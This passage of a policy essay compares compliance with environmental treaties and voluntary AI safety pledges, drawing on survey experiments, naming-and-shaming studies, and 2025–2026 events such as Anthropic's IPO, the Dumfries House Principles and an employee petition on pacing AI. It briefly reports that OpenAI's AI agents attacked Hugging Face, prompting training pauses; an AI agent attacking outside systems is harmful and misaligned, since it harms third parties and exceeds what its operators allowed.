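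China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected to need far more refrigeration as they grew richer, and neither had caused much of the damage to the ozone layer. At a 1990 meeting, the richer members agreed to set up a fund that would pay poorer countries the extra cost of doing without CFCs, with more money if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also agreed at the 1990 meeting to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Every UN member state has since ratified the treaty, and members report their production and consumption each year.

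States therefore had several reasons to comply with the Montreal Protocol that voluntary AI pledges don't provide, and none depended on reputation. A trade penalty made it expensive to stay out, a fund reduced the cost of joining, and substitutes made the cuts cheaper each year.

### Do environmental groups get stronger promises?

Civil society was present throughout the ozone case, but a single case can't show how much difference it made, so researchers have looked for patterns across many treaties. *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2013) uses a database of environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998 to compare how strongly states committed themselves with how much environmental groups took part in the talks. It measures both groups' access to official negotiations and how many took part. The count gives less weight to marginal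 participants, so two groups with good access and one with little count as about 2.6 groups rather than three.

Commitments were stronger when groups had more access to negotiations and when more groups took part. Access and numbers also affected each other's influence, but not in the way Böhmelt and Betzold expected. They call these associations and do not claim that the groups caused the stronger commitments. Groups may be drawn to negotiations that are already likely to produce something ambitious, and states sometimes exclude them from talks on the issues that matter most to those states. Statistical checks for such reverse causation help, but the data record how many groups took part much better than what they did during the negotiations.

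In *Is There a Democracy–Civil Society Paradox in Global Environmental Governance?*, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi (2013) measured how long 153 countries took to ratify each of 268 global environmental treaties between 1973 and 2006. For every additional environmental group in a country, the country's chance of ratifying a given treaty at a given time rose by about 3%. When they accounted for how democratic the country was, the increase fell to 1.8%.

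This effect is an average, and it differed greatly between political systems. One more environmental group raised the chance of ratification by 5.6% in a full autocracy but by only 1.5% in a full democracy. With further controls for wealth, trade and the behaviour of neighbouring countries, the effect in the most democratic countries disappeared or became slightly negative. Bernauer and colleagues suggest that voters in a democracy have other ways to make their wishes known, and that its politicians have reason to ratify popular treaties even without pressure from campaigners. Groups may also get in one another's way as they multiply. The estimates concern the effect of adding one more group, so they don't show that democracies would do as well with none.

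Including non-state groups after a treaty exists also seems to help. *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reports that, across 154 countries and 178 agreements from 1950 to 2011, countries were more likely to ratify treaties that gave these groups greater access to members' meetings.

Ratifying a treaty does not itself reduce pollution. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the agreements in their data may be weak, and that governments can ratify them to show the public they are concerned. They also suggest that strong groups in democracies may slow ratification because those groups would make the government carry out what it signed. The United States, which helped negotiate the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty but never ratified it, may be an example. If they are right, a state that ratifies quickly may expect little pressure to comply.

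### What a Paris pledge does to public opinion

The Paris Agreement has no fine or trade penalty for missing a target, so any members that keep their promises must do so because they want to or because someone at home or abroad would punish them for failing. Survey experiments can test part of this, since researchers can vary the pledge while holding everything else constant.

In late 2018, after Donald Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Tingley and Tomz surveyed 2,230 American adults for *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2020). They asked respondents to imagine the country's future. Some read that the government had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, while others read that it had refused to join. All respondents then chose between policies, one of which would cut emissions by 25% and add $32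 a month to household energy bills.

A pledge raised the share of respondents who preferred that policy to doing nothing from 64% to 78%. The effect was larger when the alternative was a 10% cut costing $10 a month, with support for the more ambitious policy rising from 36% to 65%. Republicans, Democrats and independents all moved in the same direction. Reading that the agreement carries no penalties made no difference.

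A follow-up with 1,574 people varied the price. Even when the 25% cut cost $64 a month, a pledge raised support for it over the cheaper policy from 27% to 63%. At $128 a month, support rose from 19% to 45%, still short of a majority. So a pledge can help a government adopt a moderately expensive policy that voters would otherwise reject, but it probably won't win majority support for a policy that most people find unaffordable.

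### Whom shaming moves

Naming and shaming means publicly criticising a party for falling short. In Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), 2,884 American adults read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. The accounts they read differed in what the government did next and in whether many foreign countries said that the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table gives the share who approved of the government's conduct.

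| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism mainly hurt a government that had done a little and hoped to get credit for it. It barely affected one that kept its word, or one that did nothing, which hardly anyone approved of in the first place. Without foreign criticism, the government that had done a little would gain only 9 points of approval by going from a 5% cut to the full 25%. If foreigners criticised it only when it fell short, it would gain about 30 points.

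Partial compliance is tempting because a government that isn't shamed could earn most of the available approval with a fifth of the promised cut. Critics can shame it for the rest only if its promise was specific enough for them to measure the shortfall, and somebody does so.

Governments can also respond to criticism. In two further experiments, with 1,160 and 1,214 respondents, the US government either apologised and promised to do better or told other countries to stop meddling. An apology reduced the damage from 22 points to 8, while defiance reduced it only to 16. Tingley and Tomz don't know how long the public would go on accepting apologies from a government that never improved, because respondents read about only one episode.

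A fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, found no clear difference between criticism from allies and from other countries. Respondents' party mattered more, with shaming for a 5% cut lowering approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. *The Domestic Impact of International Shaming* (Koliev, Page and Tallberg, 2022) found a similar pattern in Sweden, where criticism from abroad had most effect on people who already favoured climate action and international cooperation. The criticism moved opinion less on climate change than on human rights, and a reply from the Swedish government seemed to weaken the effect of criticism of its climate policy but not of its human rights record.

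### From opinion to policy

Respondents in these experiments learn of the pledge, the shortfall and the criticism in a few sentences, then state an opinion that has no consequences for them. Real voters may never hear about any of it, or may care more about other things. A government can also lose approval over its climate policy without changing it. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) note in *Do Pledges Bind?* that researchers have found only weak and inconsistent links between what the public wants from international agreements and what governments do.

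In a survey experiment, 2,013 American adults each made ten choices between imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates differed in their position on the US climate pledge and in other respects, including age, party, experience and tax policy. Candidates who intended to break the pledge lost six percentage points of the vote on average, a larger effect than that of their position on health care or immigration. The loss was 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly preferred candidates who would break the pledge.

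Party loyalty weakened the effect in contests between the two parties, where it would matter most. Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67% of the time overall and 60% of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. Rejecting the pledge is riskier in a primary, where voters choose between candidates of the same party. A politician who depends on Republican votes has little to fear in either kind of contest. This may be why the United States has treated the Paris Agreement so differently under different presidents.

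In another experiment, Casler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the policy. All respondents read about a president with generally pro-climate policies, but only some read that those policies would probably help the country meet its climate goals. That group approved of the president more. The target seems to have given them a standard for judging a policy that was otherwise hard to assess. Similarly, in about 95,000 short clips about climate change from American and British television, speakers who mentioned Paris were roughly ten percentage points more likely to use words such as "target", "meet" or "fail".

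Koliev, Duit and Park (2024), in *The Impact of INGO Climate Shaming on National Laws*, studied laws that governments had passed rather than hypothetical votes. They used software to search news reports from 1990 to 2020 for cases in which international environmental groups criticised a country over climate change, and found 12,947, aimed at 176 countries. Where criticism was nearly three times as frequent, the odds that a country would pass a climate law two years later were about a third higher. The link was stronger for countries that depended heavily on trade. It was also stronger for those that had signed more climate agreements, apparently because critics could hold governments to what they had signed.

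The data count laws without measuring how strict they are, so some of the governments may have passed weak laws to appease their critics. Other causes are also hard to rule out, because a heavily criticized country may be changing for its own reasons. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that shaming affects only public opinion, because it links criticism to new legislation. It does not show that emissions fall as a result.

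### Where experts expect shaming to work

Participants in climate negotiations tend to think naming and shaming works, at least on some countries. A team that included the political scientist David Victor surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. The results appeared in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% approved of using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate performance.

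The optimists mostly came from democracies with strong institutions, a worried public and ambitious, credible targets, above all in Europe. The researchers expect shaming to work less well in the United States and least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. If they are right, shaming mainly helps keep willing countries to their commitments and does little to persuade reluctant ones to act. Preventing backsliding can still be valuable. Victor's co-author Emily Carlton points to European governments that could have switched back to coal after Russia invaded Ukraine and largely did not, though high gas prices and energy security also influenced their decisions.

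These are the expectations of people with years of experience in the process, and records of behaviour only partly support them. In their analysis of climate laws, Koliev, Duit and Park expected democracies to respond more to criticism but found no sign that they did. Bernauer and colleagues, as described above, found that an additional environmental group made more difference in autocracies than in democracies. The outcomes differ (a law, a ratified treaty, a country's whole climate performance), so the findings may be compatible, but it would be rash to assume that public pressure works only in democracies.

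The experts also wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the United Nations to do the shaming. UC San Diego reports that earlier studies found these organisations bad at it, because their job is to get countries to cooperate. Campaigners and journalists do it more effectively. So in a voluntary system, the bodies with the most trusted information may be the least willing to use it to shame anyone.

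### The good news about compliance

By the mid-1990s many scholars of international law had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises, usually without any threat of punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement mattered less than people supposed. They argued that states broke treaties mostly because the text was ambiguous, the states lacked the means to comply, or change took time. They thought help and discussion would do more good than penalties.

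In their 1996 article "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that it often was not. States might be complying because they had promised to do little more than they would have done anyway. On this view, what matters is an agreement's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

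Suppose a country expects to cut its emissions by 20% because it is closing old coal plants. If it pledges 20%, it will comply without monitoring or penalties, but the pledge will have achieved nothing. If it pledges 40%, it must make the other 20 points of cuts at its own expense and will gain by cheating. Deeper pledges therefore create a greater temptation to cheat and need larger penalties to prevent it. Perfect compliance without enforcement is a reason to suspect that the pledges required little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

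Helsinki fits this argument almost exactly. It set a uniform target with no penalty, and every party complied, but its effect on emissions is hard to detect. Montreal also fits, since it demanded the most change of these treaties and included trade measures. China's Paris target also looks shallow, since by one account it formalized a slowdown in coal use that smog had already forced.

Defenders of soft agreements can reasonably point to the ozone treaty, which went from no limits to a 50% cut to a complete phase-out within five years. Judging it by its depth in 1985 would have missed the cuts it made possible. Meetings and reports may also change what governments want, so the course they "would have followed anyway" may not be a fixed baseline for measuring a treaty's effect. The experiments on Paris partly support this, since reading that their country had made a pledge made Americans willing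 to pay for larger cuts. Downs and his co-authors could reply that the Montreal Protocol deepened once substitutes had made deep cuts affordable and penalties were in place to protect them, so a weak agreement without either might stay weak.

A shallow pledge may even do harm. Tingley and Tomz tested pledges of different sizes on another 1,248 people. When the government had made no pledge, 36% preferred a 25% cut to a 10% cut. When it had pledged 10%, only 28% did, because the smaller cut now counted as keeping a promise. Pledging more than the proposed cut was also less effective than pledging the same amount. Support for the 25% cut was 57% after a 30% pledge and 65% after a 25% pledge.

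*The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that social pressure may draw countries into targets they are unwilling or unable to meet, and that widespread failure could then damage confidence in the whole agreement. A government that fears shaming may set a high target and miss it, or protect itself by setting a lower one, depending on whether critics pay more attention to the announcement or to the results ten years later.

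### Paris pledges and actual emissions

The Paris Agreement set out to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Global greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 2.3% more than the year before.

The same assessment shows that governments' targets were too weak and that governments were not on course to meet them. If every country met its target in full, the world would warm by about 2.3 to 2.5°C this century. Under the policies then in force, it would warm by about 2.8°C, which is 0.3 to 0.5°C more. Meeting the targets would still leave warming above the agreement's goals by at least that much.

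Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when policies pointed to more than 3°C. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries account for a good part of the improvement, much as substitutes helped reduce the use of CFCs. Nobody has measured how much the pledges contributed. Only about a third of the Paris Agreement's members had submitted new targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026 and faced no penalty under the treaty.

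## How far does reputation explain developers' pledges?

Reputation can make restraint worthwhile for a developer only if people with something to offer notice the restraint and care about it. The value of their goodwill (R in the earlier illustration) and the chance that they can see the restraint (p) both depend on who they are. A researcher weighing two job offers can ask friends inside each company how it treats safety, while someone buying shares relies mostly on what the company publishes.

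### Recruits

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and developers compete hard to hire them. If some of these people care about safety, a developer with a reputation for it can hire them more easily or pay them less. Experiments in other kinds of work suggest that workers do care about the social value of their jobs. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) advertised real jobs and found that presenting the work as socially useful raised applications by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. These were data-entry jobs, though, and AI researchers choosing between very large offers may respond differently.

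The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The figure doesn't show why they moved. Safety may have drawn some to Anthropic, but the company was also growing fast, which made its shares attractive.

Amodei describes a more specific mechanism as part of his "race to the top". When someone with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that "many" joined for such a reason. He adds that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example also leads the field, which gives a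 developer that believes in the race to the top a reason to stay ahead.

Amodei refers only to "practice X" and names no company that copied one, so outsiders can't check his account against dates or hiring records. Still, giving this account would be odd for a company that only wanted to win recruits, since it would keep quiet about what had attracted them. Anthropic may also gain when a rival copies an expensive safeguard, because the rival then bears that cost too.

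Rivals copy one another's announcements. In September 2026, within hours of Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, TheWrap reported. Pressure from recruits is unlikely to have worked that quickly. Altman was more likely responding to the publicity, or to worries that he said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, doubts that recruits' explanations for choosing Anthropic are reliable. A candidate who wants a job there has to fit its culture, so the candidate praises practice X. The rival company that the candidate turned down then hears that X was the reason and overestimates how much X matters for hiring. The head of Anthropic also asks recruits to pass this message on, which makes it awkward for them to admit that the pay was better.

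Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good even so. A rival that adopts a safeguard because of a polite exaggeration has still adopted it. But the safeguard would depend on a mistake, which the rival could discover by dropping the safeguard and finding that it hired just as well. Evidence that candidates had accepted less money to work where the safeguard was in place would answer the objection better than anything candidates say.

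### Business customers and officials

A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments loses money if the agent cheats or leaks data, so it has good reason to pay for a model that behaves well. It has much less reason to pay for a promise to guard against the misuse of pathogens, because everyone benefits from that promise, including the bank's competitors. Customers therefore probably reward the parts of a safety record that make the product more reliable, and leave the developer to pay to prevent rarer, larger disasters.

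Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers than about recruits, writing only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed corporate users of AI in mid-2025 and found that they chose models mainly for performance and that only 11% had switched supplier in the previous year. If few customers leave for any reason, a developer is unlikely to lose many over its safety record.

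Governments are also customers, and they do not always reward restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. That weekend, Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Anthropic thus lost one customer over the refusal but apparently gained others, though downloading a free app is a small commitment and the publicity alone might have produced the rise.

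Officials can also make a developer's conduct easier to see. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House task force on AI has set deadlines for four promises in the September accord. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. But a missed deadline is easy to notice, so the deadlines raise p even if officials never impose a penalty.

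### Investors and the two share offerings

Investors might pay more for shares in a careful developer because they expect fewer lawsuits, bans and accidents. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 looked like a chance to profit from this. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something". TheWrap also pointed to a financial benefit, because training frontier models is expensive and talk of a slowdown could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move.

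These are opinions about incentives from before the sale. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering was the largest on record, though the valuation fell short of the $2 trillion target that TheWrap had mentioned. Neither the amount raised nor the valuation shows how much investors paid for safety, because there was no otherwise identical company without Anthropic's reputation for comparison.

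The share price afterwards is not much more informative. It fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, as Fortune reported. In between, Amodei publicly announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run. The October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so careful investors learned little from the announcement. The price rise suggests that a known delay of several weeks did not stop investors from buying, but it doesn't show that they welcomed the delay.

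On the day of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own offering because "everything happening with safety" made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". This seems at first to contradict the idea that safety talk helps to sell shares, because if a public argument about safety raised the price of AI shares in general, OpenAI should have wanted to sell too.

But a concern for reputation could have led Anthropic to speak and OpenAI to wait. Investors would have asked OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, whereas for Anthropic the same argument drew attention to a strength. Altman may equally have meant what he said, since a listed company faces more pressure to release products quickly. He also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, which suggests that it gave up little by waiting.

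Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company has a mixed record, sometimes doing the right thing despite a short-term loss, sometimes failing to, and sometimes being forced into its choice. Even a real sacrifice would not rule out reputation as the motive, because a company might accept the loss to make its commitment credible to others.

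Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training, in February 2026, is harder to explain as an attempt to win over investors. If the company meant to attract them that autumn with its reputation for safety, the withdrawal had weakened one of the best-known grounds for that reputation. Perhaps Anthropic expected few investors to read the policy, or thought they would care more about its freedom to keep training. In either case, concern for its reputation did not stop the company from withdrawing the promise.

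### What prestige obtained at Buckingham Palace

King Charles III can neither regulate AI companies nor offer them large contracts, so the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a fair test of how much prestige can achieve.

King Charles invited about 30 senior industry figures to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September. A royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Freedom Bunker reported that he nevertheless warned the meeting of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether there would be means of control "before it is all too late". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, replied that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause.

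The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks in which the participants developed a text. The King launched it at a palace reception on 4 December. The ten principles, as paraphrased in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) and by Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, are:

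1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power over AI brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
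9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. It can and should widen the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people.

The fuller text is more specific than this list in places. It would keep humans in charge of decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and it rejects human approval that is only a formality. It also calls for red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems. But it leaves those red lines to an international agreement, so the companies did not promise to observe them in the meantime.

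Reports differ on the companies' involvement with the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them "signatories", but Freedom Bunker reports that none formally signed, and Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* reports that they signed no formal document. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that leading technology firms agreed to the principles, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" them.

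The organiser's own announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), is more careful than most of this coverage. It lists "participants from" the companies among the contributors and does not state that any company adopted the principles. The only AI executive it quotes, George Osborne of OpenAI, welcomed them. The best reading is that company staff helped write the text, some executives praised it publicly, and no company signed it.

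Prestige helped attract participants. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's AI institute, on the "cachet" of coming to Buckingham Palace. But the appeal of prestige had limits. Huang attended the September meeting but not the launch, and The National reports that Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the meeting and a regional policy leader to the launch. Demis Hassabis, the best-known technologist behind the principles, had stepped down in August from running Google's AI work.

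The guest list also makes it hard to separate prestige from politics, because a developer could impress both officials and an investor that evening. The guests included the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. The head of his AI taskforce was also there, as was Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone.

Companies that took part received their reward, an invitation and favourable coverage, by the time of the launch. The principles set no deadlines and require no reports, so the reward did not depend on what the companies did next. Confidential drafting weakened the reputational incentive further. The King mentioned "robust debate" and occasional disagreement, but outsiders can't tell which companies resisted which lines, so a company that pushed for stronger wording gets no more credit than one that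 weakened it. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* suggests watching for a company that changes a product or policy and cites the principles as the reason. That would be better evidence of influence than more endorsements.

### Promises that outsiders can see

A developer that cared only about reputation would favour promises that outsiders can see it keep. The eight White House promises of 2023 fit this only partly. Anyone can check whether a company pays bounties for reported flaws, marks AI-generated images or publishes a report on a new model. But the companies also promised to guard their model weights and to share information about dangerous capabilities with rivals, and hardly anyone outside can check how well they do either. Reputation could still help explain these promises, because a company can earn credit for announcing a measure even if outsiders can't check whether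 it follows through.

Conduct after the announcement is a better test. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and the average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. Concern for reputation would explain the low score, because companies would then neglect measures that outsiders can't see.

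Developers may also have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. A detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, and the Seoul pledge allows such secrecy. Developers also have a strong commercial interest in security, because they lose a product if a model is stolen. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero on public evidence.

Security justifies hiding the details from the public, but not from vetted assessors who can keep them confidential. A company with sound defences should be fairly willing to admit them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz reports that these evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Because companies may have this reason for secrecy as well as protecting security or hiding neglect, it is hard to tell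 why they limit access.

The prediction is easier to test on a promise that outsiders can't check, but where disclosing whether it was kept wouldn't help a thief. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Only insiders could see how the company allocated its chips. Less than a year later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that share. Competing demand for chips made the promise hard to keep. The fact that outsiders couldn't check helps explain why OpenAI could fall short for months before the public heard about it.

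## Have campaigners, employees and the public changed what developers promise?

People familiar with the work told a reporter that OpenAI's safety team had gone short of chips, which is how people outside the company found out. Campaigners, employees and voters can all press a developer over such shortfalls, but they differ in how much they know about what happens inside the company and how much they can harm it.

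### Campaigners and watchdogs

The Seoul pledge was easy to check because it was due by the Paris summit of February 2025. About a week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Later that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks, while twenty had signed the pledge.

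Several frameworks appeared in the last days before the summit, so the deadline prompted companies to write something. But some frameworks let companies do less under conditions that the Seoul text does not contain. Meta limited certain security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

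xAI had published only a draft and said that a final version would follow within three months. It missed that date, The Midas Project pointed this out, and the final version appeared in August 2025. The criticism may have hurried xAI along, but by then the company had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which calls for such a document.

Vague promises make it harder for watchdogs to hold companies to account. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman checked the White House promises for his project AI Lab Watch. He told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid bounties for reported flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. This arguably complied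 with the promise because the wording was so loose.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades developers on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also surveyed the companies, and all but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral answered. A grade probably matters most to companies that already want to look careful, and they can improve it partly by publishing more. The grades, which began in 2024, did not prevent the retreat Axios reports, though it might have gone further without them.

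Campaigners who asked developers to stop got much less. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, but the work continued. A month earlier, protesters had gone on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither company made the promise they wanted.

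Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, but his explanation suggests that the 2023 letter did not persuade him. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his mind because of what models could do by 2026.

### The letter to Google

The 2025 campaign against Google had a narrower aim. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a *model card*, the document that usually summarises a model's safety tests. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the omission broke Google's earlier promises. Google published a card a week later, with only a brief section on safety, and added a 17-page account of its tests on 28 April, according to TIME. A Google executive had explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", although Google had already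 offered the model to all its free users.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of a breach of trust. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, though TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the number at 60. They were a mixture of MPs, peers, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They wanted Google to do three things:

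- treat any model that the public can use as deployed;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each model, which governments and independent bodies tested it, and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its promises, including those made in Seoul. It also told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and three named firms had tested the model, which it had not told journalists who asked earlier. The institute had received the model only after its public release.

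The letter came four months after the full safety report, so it can't have prompted it. The press criticism in early April is more likely to have influenced it, although Google said at the time that a model card was coming anyway. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day, named several outside testers and said that the British institute had received early access. That is close to what the signatories had asked for. But Google had also signed the EU's code of practice over the summer, and California had passed a law in September requiring large developers to publish safety information with new models. The letter may have helped, but Google would have had good reason to change without it.

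Campaigners also shamed the nearest company, which was not necessarily the worst. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. xAI, by comparison, had released Grok 4 in July with no safety report.

Environmental groups could compare a country's measured sulphur emissions with the 30% cut it had promised. But nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and most of the evidence comes from the developer. AI campaigners therefore tend to count missing documents and days of delay, and a company can publish every document on time without making its models any safer.

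### Why staff have more leverage

Employees can see much of what a company does and, unlike campaigners, can withdraw work it needs. When a senior researcher leaves, the developer loses work in progress, and a rival may gain someone who knows which experiments failed.

OpenAI's staff showed how much employee pressure can achieve after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He was back within days. But they used their leverage to restore a chief executive rather than to win safety commitments, and the crisis had also put a lucrative sale of employee shares in doubt. Several of the people most worried about safety appear not to have signed.

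Employees worried about safety are usually a minority, and a company can replace a few people much more easily than nearly everyone. Many also hold shares that gain value if the company moves fast. At Anthropic, the belief that a careful company should stay ahead gives worried employees a reason not to leave, and those who think every rival would do worse can't very convincingly threaten to join one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first".

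### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition that appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. It doesn't ask companies to do anything, including slow down.

The list had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The number soon passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) reproduced an early estimate of how many people at the three largest sources of signatures had signed, using rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

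| Employer | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies. OpenAI's statement was more guarded. The company said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work.

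Executives also signed the petition, so it was hardly a case of staff opposing management. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

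Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accused the drafters of understating the danger. He said "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking incidents while the signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. That seems tactically right, but a company can endorse such a text without changing its plans.

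Nolan reports that, "partly in response" to the petition, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. The petition probably played only a small part. The day after it appeared, Mowshowitz was already citing a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had partly paused because of the Hugging Face attack. On 28 August, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

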